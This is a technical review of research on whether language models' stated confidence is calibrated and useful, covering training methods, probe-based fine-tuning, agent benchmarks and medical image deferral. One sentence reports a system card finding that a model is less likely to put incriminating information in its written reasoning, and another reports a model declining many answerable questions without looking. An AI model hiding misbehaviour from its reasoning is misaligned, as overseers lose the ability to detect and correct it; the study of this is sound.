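A model can learn only from the reports it samples. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three recent open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. They trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, with the reward from Damani and colleagues, but its stated confidence still clustered at a few high values.

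The reason follows from how the training works. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states value $i$, $u_i$ the average reward for that value, and $J$ the average reward over all values. The push toward value $i$ is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

A model can keep using a few confidence values even when it has useful information and would earn more reward by reporting it, because training only weakly reinforces values the model rarely states. Suppose that for the 60% answer, the model states 0.95 in 99 samples out of 100 and 0.6 in the other. Stating 0.6 earns 0.1225 more reward, but the push toward it is only 0.01 × 0.121, or 0.0012. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be 0.5 × 0.061, about 25 times as strong. This calculation leaves out that real training rescales rewards within each group of samples, so the slowdown may differ in practice.

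Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, fine-tunes the model on examples spread evenly across the confidence scale before reinforcement learning begins. They sampled 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The model learns to copy reasoning only from the right answers, but it learns confidence from the wrong ones too.

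| Qwen3-8B | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |

In this comparison, AUROC under the calibration reward rose from 0.72 to 0.82 on mathematics, although the paper reports that it failed to increase. Reinforcement learning therefore improved discrimination despite the bunching, and the extra stage improved it slightly more. Fine-tuning alone nearly halved ECE on other tasks but made discrimination worse, which suggests that the model learned to be less confident in general without learning which unfamiliar answers to doubt.

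The confidence scale also matters more after training. With reinforcement learning alone, AUROC on mathematics was 0.74 for a model that reported low, medium or high confidence, 0.79 for one that used a 0–9 scale, and 0.82 for one that reported probabilities. For the untrained models in Merdjanovska and colleagues' experiment, a 0–9 scale worked as well as a 0–100 scale. A finer scale presumably helps only once a model can make finer distinctions in its confidence.

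### A pre-registered failure and its rescue

Supervised fine-tuning is simpler, because researchers show the model examples of the confidence it should have stated. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) argued in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that prompting isn't enough for good calibration, but that training on a small set of right and wrong answers can be. In a study on Gemma 3 4B, the results depended heavily on which training examples were used.

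In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions. He turned the number of correct answers into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. He calls this signal self-consistency, but it measures accuracy rather than agreement among the samples, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times gets a target of 5%. Calculating the target requires an answer key. The signal predicts correct answers with a near-perfect AUROC of 0.999 because it is itself a count of correct answers.

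Cacioli registered the procedure and a decision rule before collecting any evaluation data. To avoid training on wrong content, he kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, so the decision rule required him to stop.

The filter had removed nearly all the low targets, and almost all the rest were near 95%, so the model could fit them by writing 95% for every question. Cacioli then dropped the filter, trained on all 2,000 questions, and got an AUROC of 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so the improvement didn't come from learning the format.

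After the rescue, the model used almost only two values:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% |
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% |

Ninety-nine percent of these reports are collapsed by Goel and colleagues' measure, but they separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's token probabilities did before training (0.701). The two values clearly come from the training questions, since the model got all ten samples right or all ten wrong on 85% of them. The reports are still about 18 points too extreme at each end, which recalibration could fix.

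A post-hoc result is weaker evidence because the researcher chose the change after seeing the first outcome. Of the many possible changes, one that happens to work on a particular model and test set is more likely to end up in the paper. Pre-registration guards against this, but the rescue was not pre-registered. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large effect, and the diagnosis is convincing, but the result comes from one model and one random seed. The reported figures also need checking, because Cacioli puts the gain at 0.168, with an interval from 0.132 to 0.203, while the two scores differ by 0.220.

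Accuracy on trivia dropped by about the same amount with and without the filter, so the wrong answers in the training data probably weren't the cause. On MMLU, the exam questions, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, a surprisingly large gain from training on 2,000 trivia questions. The fine-tuned model wrote its answers in a different format, and Cacioli used a different parser to read them, so I would want a replication before believing the gain. AUROC on MMLU rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

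### Fine-tuning on a probe's scores

Miao and Ungar used steering to make a model's stated confidence match a probe's estimate, without retraining. In *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), Cacioli tried to produce this match through fine-tuning. He trained a linear probe to predict whether a model's answers were right, then used the probe's scores as confidence targets. The scores are continuous, so the targets don't cluster at two values. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and adds small trainable matrices to some of them.

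Across eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, stated confidence before fine-tuning averaged about 95% to 99%, while the probes had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 on all but one model. After fine-tuning, the stated confidence of models with up to 32 billion parameters recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. If these percentages are plain ratios of AUROCs, they are less impressive than they sound, because guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, which is already 63% of a probe's 0.80. Averaged over six random seeds per model, the AUROC was 0.836 for Llama 8B, 0.801 for Qwen 7B and 0.771 for Mistral 7B, which partly addresses the concern about relying on a single seed.

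At 70 billion parameters, the method needed two stages of training and closed only 66% of the gap. That improvement was in the probabilities of the confidence tokens, not in the written number. The signal transferred to two other sets of factual questions, with AUROCs of 0.757 on Natural Questions and 0.834 on PopQA. Both sets closely resemble the trivia questions used in the study, so these results are weak evidence of transfer to subjects such as mathematics.

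Cacioli interprets the original failure as a routing problem, in which the information exists but doesn't reach the position where the model writes its confidence. Patching hidden states at that position reproduced 91% of the effect in one direction and 89% in the other, while patching in the middle of the question had no effect. This is good evidence about where the trained model's confidence signal acts, but it doesn't show that the original model had a blocked route, because fine-tuning could have built a new one. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also argues that training sharpens a signal the model already has, but describes its results only as consistent with that view.

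The case for a readout fault is stronger when a very small change repairs the answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tested models that had to judge, yes or no, whether a candidate answer was valid. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid and invalid candidates at 0.887 to 0.980 without any training, and a probe added only 0.008 for the model with 8 billion parameters. The answers themselves were unreliable because the cut-off between yes and no was in the wrong place, and moving it repaired them. Moving a cut-off can't add information about which answers are wrong, so the model must already have had it. But this was a yes-or-no judgement, and weighting the digits of a stated percentage recovered far less in Merdjanovska and colleagues' experiment.

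### Whether a trained report draws on the model's own state

A fine-tuned model could give informative confidence scores by imitating a probe, or by learning which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, as an outside observer could. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) makes a similar objection to calibration research in general, arguing that such research often confuses judging an answer's content with having access to the state of the model that produced it.

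Cacioli's shuffled control in the Gemma study can't distinguish the role of the model's own state from that of question difficulty, because shuffling breaks the targets' link to both. He also compared answers within groups of similarly difficult questions and found no clear improvement, but that test is badly suited to reports with only two values.

Even without this training, models can use the shortcut of basing their confidence on how famous the subject is. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models without the training tended to rate their confidence 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, whether the model knew the particular fact explained only about 2% of the variation in its ratings.

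Damani and colleagues also trained a separate classifier that read the questions and solutions but had no access to the hidden states of the model that wrote them. On mathematics, its AUROC was 0.78, the same as the best result for trained stated confidence, so a report can be this informative without access to the model's hidden states. On the six datasets other than HotpotQA, the trained model did better than the classifier (0.68 against 0.58). This might reflect access to its own state, but it could equally come from its written analysis or the different kind of training.

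Comparing a model's stated confidence before and after reasoning can rule out the simplest objection, that its reports depend only on how hard the question looks at first. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence at both points. On one set of mathematics problems, a 30-billion-parameter model's confidence before reasoning averaged 0.94 on problems it would get right and 0.91 on those it would get wrong. After reasoning, the averages were 0.87 and 0.65. The second report must therefore depend on something more than first impressions, but that could be the written solution, which another model could read just as well.

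Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, come closest to separating the explanations. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. They then compared the predictions with this probability and with a measure of how concentrated the model's choice was over $M$ options:

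$$\text{concentration} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options. Accuracy and concentration differ widely when a model gives a wrong option high probability. With four options, a model that gives 97% to a wrong one and 1% to each of the others has an accuracy of 0.01 but a concentration of 0.88.

On arithmetic questions close to its training data, one model's trained confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with concentration, or how settled the model is on an answer. On medical topics absent from its training, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with concentration. In models trained on arithmetic, confidence also switched to tracking concentration on science or medical questions. Yax and colleagues conclude that training teaches a model both a local record of which questions it gets right and a more general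 reading of how settled it is on an answer.

The objection is partly right. Near the training data, much of the success may come from learned knowledge about questions. Farther away, the report seems to use something about the model's own state, but that signal fails when the model is consistently wrong, and those are the errors that matter most. The trained confidence in this experiment was the output of an added linear layer rather than a number written in text. Yax and colleagues also didn't test whether another model could predict the concentration from the question alone.

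One potentially decisive experiment is to train a second model on the same targets, show it the same questions and answers, and compare the two models on questions where one is right and the other is wrong. Ashuach and colleagues did this with probes and found that probing a model's own activations gave only a slight advantage over probing another model's. The same comparison would work for stated confidence.

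Another test is to change the model while keeping the questions the same. After confidence training, researchers could teach the model a random half of a set of invented facts and then ask about all of them. Its stated confidence should rise only for the facts it has learned if it draws on its own internal state, but would be the same for both halves if it relies on how hard the questions look.

Two papers offer some evidence that models can learn to report what they encode. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) reports that trained self-assessment generalised to newly acquired knowledge, which would be hard to explain if the models had only memorised which questions were hard. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, models were trained only to choose between answering a question and delegating it, but their confidence reports improved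 as well. They can't have been copying target numbers, though they could still have learned which questions were hard. Nobody appears to have run either decisive experiment on a model fine-tuned on probe scores, where imitation is the most obvious alternative explanation.

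## Stated confidence of current models at work, and what a cut-off on it achieves

Outsiders can't probe large commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they can't test whether these models carry error signals that their stated confidence leaves out. They can only study the text, which may be getting less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it, though this concerns misbehaviour rather than ordinary mistakes. Outsiders can still compare a model's stated confidence with whether its answers are correct, which is enough to find out whether that confidence helps a user decide which answers to check.

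### Agents working on satellite data

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarthRecord*, asked twelve models about changes to forests, lakes, snow and cities at 56 sites. The models worked as agents, meaning that they could write and run code, view images and take many steps before answering. They had up to an hour per question to work through raw satellite data going back to 1984, and they answered each question in three separate runs. With each answer they gave a confidence between 0 and 1. Here are the results for seven of the models, leaving out runs in which a model said there was too little evidence to answer:

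| Model | AUROC | Mean confidence, right / wrong | Answers at 0.9 or above | Right at 0.9 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 0.71 / 0.52 | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 1.9% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.87 / 0.78 | 45.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.76 | 0.86 / 0.73 | 41.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.70 | 0.87 / 0.81 | 52.4% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 | 0.94 / 0.90 | 89.1% | 84.9% |
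| GPT-6 Luna | 0.67 | 0.74 / 0.60 | 20.6% | 80.5% |

Stated confidence doesn't collapse in every current model. Claude Opus 5.5 is underconfident, since about 90% of its answers were right but its stated confidence averaged only about 0.70. Gemini 3 Flash fits the older pattern of overconfidence, with an average of about 0.93 and an accuracy of 81%.

These figures also show roughly what a user would get by accepting answers at or above a cut-off and checking the rest:

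| Model and cut-off | Share accepted | Wrong among accepted | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 0.9 | 2% | 0% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 0.7 | 63% | 4% | 21% |
| GPT-6 Sol, 0.9 | 41% | 4% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 0.9 | 89% | 15% | 53% |

A cut-off of 0.9 is nearly useless for Opus because it rejects almost every answer. At 0.7, Opus's accepted answers are about as reliable as GPT-6 Sol's at 0.9, and there are more of them. A fixed rule such as "trust anything above 90%" therefore doesn't work across models.

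Gemini's stated confidence is more useful than its AUROC of 0.67 suggests, at least for finding some of the errors. More than half of its answers with confidence below 0.9 were wrong. Checking those answers, 11% of the total, would find about 39 of its 130 errors and miss the other 91.

Some of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers comes from the kind of question. All twelve models were less confident, and less accurate, on questions that asked them to map a change from the images. For Opus, question type accounts for about a third of the gap between 0.72 and 0.57, based on a rough calculation from the published averages. The rest could reflect how hard individual questions were.

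The models could also express doubt by declining to answer, and some used this option badly. On questions about what was on the ground, such as whether a forest had burned, GPT-6 Astra declined in 39% of runs, mostly without viewing an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three runs, yet Opus answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. Astra's AUROC of 0.78 therefore covers only the answers it gave.

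In one test, which resembles the planted-error experiment, Zhang, Sun and colleagues altered one satellite's readings, usually by scaling them up or down by as much as 20% from 2018 onward, and left the other satellites' data unchanged. An agent could detect every alteration by comparing satellites, but 53.5% of previously right answers became wrong. Only 21% of the wrong runs in those cases mentioned the break in the data, and 3.5% attributed it to the instrument. The confidence figures above come from the unaltered data, so they don't show whether confidence fell when the readings were false.

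### The same model on a quicker task

GPT-6 Sol's confidence was much less helpful when it had to give a quick verdict. Liu, Xue and colleagues (*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, 2026) asked the model whether each of 9,852 items contained a particular kind of error, such as a false fact, a self-contradiction or a claim that the source document didn't support. It had to answer yes or no, with a probability for each option and no explanation.

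Its stated confidence was at least 0.9 on 88% of these decisions, and those contained 69% of its errors. On the satellite questions, its confidence was that high on 41% of answers, and those contained only about 15% of its errors. Its average confidence as a judge was 0.16 higher than its accuracy.

But it would be a mistake to read the 69% as an error rate. Most of the errors were at high confidence because most of the decisions were. If $e$ is the overall error rate, the rates on either side of the cut-off are

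$$\frac{0.69\,e}{0.88} \approx 0.78\,e \quad\text{at 0.9 or above,} \qquad \frac{0.31\,e}{0.12} \approx 2.6\,e \quad\text{below it.}$$

A verdict below 0.9 was about three times as likely to be wrong as one at 0.9 or above. Checking the 12% of verdicts below 0.9 would find 31% of the errors, almost the same trade-off as with Gemini 3 Flash on satellite data.

Several things could explain why the same model did so much worse as a judge. It gave no explanation with its verdict, whereas the satellite agents ran code and summarized their method and its caveats. In a two-way choice, confidence in the chosen option can't fall below 0.5, which leaves less of the scale to use. Some of the apparent errors may be faults in the labels, which came from six datasets with different definitions of an error. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

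The verdict itself can be more informative than the stated confidence. When GPT-6 Sol checked responses against a source document, it missed 5.9% of the faulty responses and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the sound ones. Given how many faulty and sound responses the test contained, about 36% of its "faulty" verdicts were wrong, compared with about 4% of its "sound" verdicts. A confidence cut-off is therefore useful only if it works better than accepting every "sound" verdict and checking every "faulty" one.

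### When confidence repeats the answer

In a study of brain scans, readers could learn little more from a model's stated confidence than which answer it had given. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, asked eight open models whether an image slice showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. They used 1,206 slices from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and 2,682 from healthy volunteers. The models answered yes or no and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. A clinic might want to accept answers with confidence above some threshold and send the other scans to a clinician.

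For the patients' scans, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues already knew the right answers when they tried every possible threshold on each model's stated confidence. No threshold kept the error rate among accepted answers to 5% or less for any of the eight models. With a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B could keep 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could keep more than 2.5%. Choosing the threshold with hindsight makes these results look better than they would in practice, so the failure at 5% is strong evidence against the method on these scans.

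Gemma's average confidence helps to explain the failure. Over all the scans, it was 0.969 for a correct "yes" and 0.970 for an incorrect one, and 0.905 for a "no" whether right or wrong. Its accuracy figures imply these counts:

| Gemma-4-12B's answer | Patients, right / wrong | Volunteers, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 517 / 109 | 0 / 1,274 |
| No | 257 / 323 | 1,408 / 0 |

Suppose, as a simplification, that the model stated exactly 97% with every "yes" and 90.5% with every "no". For the patients, its AUROC would be about 0.71, because "yes" was right more often than "no". This is higher than the AUROC of several models on the satellite questions, but the stated confidence would add nothing for a reader who had already seen the answer. For the volunteers, the AUROC would be 0, because every "yes" was wrong and had the higher confidence. For the two groups pooled, it would be about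 0.21.

All three scores describe the same behaviour, and none shows the model distinguishing correct "yes" answers from incorrect ones. A single pooled figure hides this in two ways. It combines "yes" and "no" answers, which can create an apparent link between confidence and accuracy. It also combines two groups of people, one in which accuracy rises with confidence and one in which it falls.

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues separate these effects with an identity for the covariance between confidence $c$ and correctness $z$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong):

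$$\mathrm{Cov}(c,z) = q(1-q)(\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}})(r_{\text{yes}}-r_{\text{no}}) + W$$

Here $q$ is the share of "yes" answers, $\mu$ is the average confidence for each answer, and $r$ is how often each answer is right. $W$ is the average covariance between confidence and correctness within each answer, weighted by how often the model gives that answer. If $W$ is zero, confidence has no linear relationship with correctness beyond what the choice of answer explains.

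For Gemma, $\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}}$ is about 0.065. The difference $r_{\text{yes}}-r_{\text{no}}$ is 0.83 − 0.44 = 0.39 for the patients and 0 − 1 = −1 for the volunteers, so the product of the two differences changes sign between the groups even if the model states its confidence in the same way for both. The measured correlation changed sign for all eight models.

If a model's confidence depends only on whether it answers "yes" or "no", a threshold can only accept all answers of one kind or all answers of both kinds. For the patients, at least 14% of each model's "yes" answers and at least 54% of its "no" answers were wrong, so such a threshold could not meet a 5% error target. With 20% errors allowed, accepting every "yes" from Gemma would keep 51.9% of the slices, while the best confidence threshold would keep 48.3%.

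The stated confidence still carried some information. Gemma could meet the 10% target on a quarter of the slices only because its confidence separated some better "yes" answers from worse ones. For Qwen3.6-27B, 20.2% of the "yes" answers were wrong, so accepting them all just missed the 20% target. Applying a confidence threshold met that target and kept 57.8% of the slices.

The usefulness of a "yes" also depends on how common abnormalities are. If a share $\pi$ of the slices shows one, and the model detects a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then

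$$\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi s + (1-\pi)f}$$

With Gemma's $s$ of 0.616 and $f$ of 0.298, 17% of its "yes" answers are wrong when 70% of slices are abnormal, as in the patient sample, and 81% are wrong when only 10% are abnormal. A threshold that works in a specialist clinic could therefore fail badly in screening, even with the same model.

Testing on healthy volunteers alone would be even worse. InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% target on their scans without deferring any, because it rarely answered "yes", but it missed 58% of the patients' abnormal slices. Confidence was also barely lower on the hardest cases. Qwen3.6-27B's detection rate nearly doubled from the smallest abnormalities to the largest, while its average confidence rose only from 0.95 to 0.96.

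The open models behind these results were bad at the task. None reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on abnormal and normal slices) of 0.70 on the patients' scans, and a model that can barely detect abnormalities may have no error signal to report. The labels are also imperfect, because they come from outlines drawn using several kinds of scan, and an abnormality might not be visible on the single slice a model saw. Four models were also tested on only large abnormalities and normal slices well away from any marked area, and all four still missed the 5% target.

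### Averages across thirty models

Pooling questions can also make stated confidence look more closely tied to a model's token probabilities than it is. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared the two in 30 open models, with confidence stated on a scale from 0 to 10. When they averaged each measure within each combination of model, task and prompt, the averages had a correlation of 0.48. But across individual questions within a combination, the average correlation was 0.135.

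The higher figure arises partly because instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) tended to score higher on both measures than base models, which produces a correlation when the two kinds are analysed together. Among the averages for instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation was −0.005. Someone choosing which answers to check needs the measures to agree on individual questions, so the higher figure doesn't help them.

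A low correlation doesn't show which measure is at fault. Reports can bunch near the top of the scale, as they do in many formats, but token probabilities can also saturate, with nearly every answer close to 100%. In either case there is too little variation for a strong correlation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues give different advice for four situations:

- When reports cluster at 9 or 10, don't use them for fine distinctions.
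- When stated confidence is high but the token probability is low, flag the answer, decline to use it or sample more answers.
- When reports are well spread and track correctness on marked examples, use them for ranking or weighting, but not as probabilities.
- When a change of tone in the prompt raises confidence, treat the rise as inflation.

The last piece of advice is based on a test in which criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks in the prompt each raised stated confidence and weakened its link to token probability.

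They also tried weighting in practice, with the small model GPT-4.1-nano. They sampled 16 answers to each question and chose one by vote. Accuracy was 73.1% with equal votes, 75.3% when votes were weighted by the model's choice of one of three confidence phrases, and 78.3% when they were weighted by its confidence scores from 0 to 10. They didn't ask the model for its confidence in the equal-vote condition, so the request could have changed the answers, but the result suggests that even poorly calibrated reports can be useful for combining answers.

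### Checking a cut-off before relying on it

A cut-off on stated confidence helps only if answers above it are wrong less often than answers below it, so no cut-off helps when the error rate is the same at every stated value. If a model uses only two values, only one split is possible, even after recalibration, and a user who needs fewer errors than that split gives can't get them by moving the cut-off.

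Anyone planning to rely on a cut-off should first try it on their own task:

1. Collect answers with the exact prompt, format and model version they plan to use, and mark each one right or wrong.
2. Count the answers and the errors at each stated value, or in narrow bands if there are many values.
3. Repeat the count within each kind of answer, such as "yes" and "no", and within each group of cases the system will serve.
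4. Compare the best cut-off with a rule that ignores confidence, such as accepting every "yes".
5. Choose the cut-off on one part of the data and measure its error rate on another.

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues recommend breaking results down by answer and group, and testing the cut-off on people whose scans were not used to choose it. Open-ended answers may have no natural "yes" and "no", but their results can be broken down by kind of question instead, such as the mapping questions in the satellite study.

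When testing whether a cut-off works, the number of errors matters more than the total number of answers. Suppose a user marks 100 answers on each side of a cut-off and finds 5 errors above it and 15 below. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 8 either way, so even 200 marked answers are barely enough to show that the error rate is lower above the cut-off.

Finding no errors at all can be misleading too. If a user marks $n$ accepted answers and all are right, the highest error rate $e$ that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

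$$(1-e)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{or roughly}\quad e \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that the error rate is below 5% therefore takes about 60 accepted answers without a single mistake. Claude Opus 5.5's perfect record at 0.9 and above in the satellite study rests on about 13 answers, which is compatible with an error rate of about 20%. (The uncertainty is probably greater still, because some of those answers may be repeat runs on the same question.)

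A cut-off can be easier to set as a share of answers than as a confidence value. Liu, Xue and colleagues did this in a study of five "decision models", which return a probability for each fixed option instead of writing text. They sent the best model's least confident answers to another model for a second verdict. With the best settings, this raised balanced accuracy by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points on three of the five kinds of error. The best share to send differed by kind of error and was zero for self-contradictions. The study used label probabilities, not numbers written in text, so the gains might not carry over to stated confidence.

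Some errors will stay above any practical cut-off, but running the model again can catch some of them. Of the wrong runs by the six best models in the satellite study, 35% were on questions that the same model got right in another run, so comparing runs would have flagged them. Users with access to the model's hidden states can also use probes as another check.

How well a cut-off works also depends on how people respond to the stated numbers, which none of these four studies tested. We therefore don't know from them whether a clinician who sees "95%" looks less carefully at the scan.
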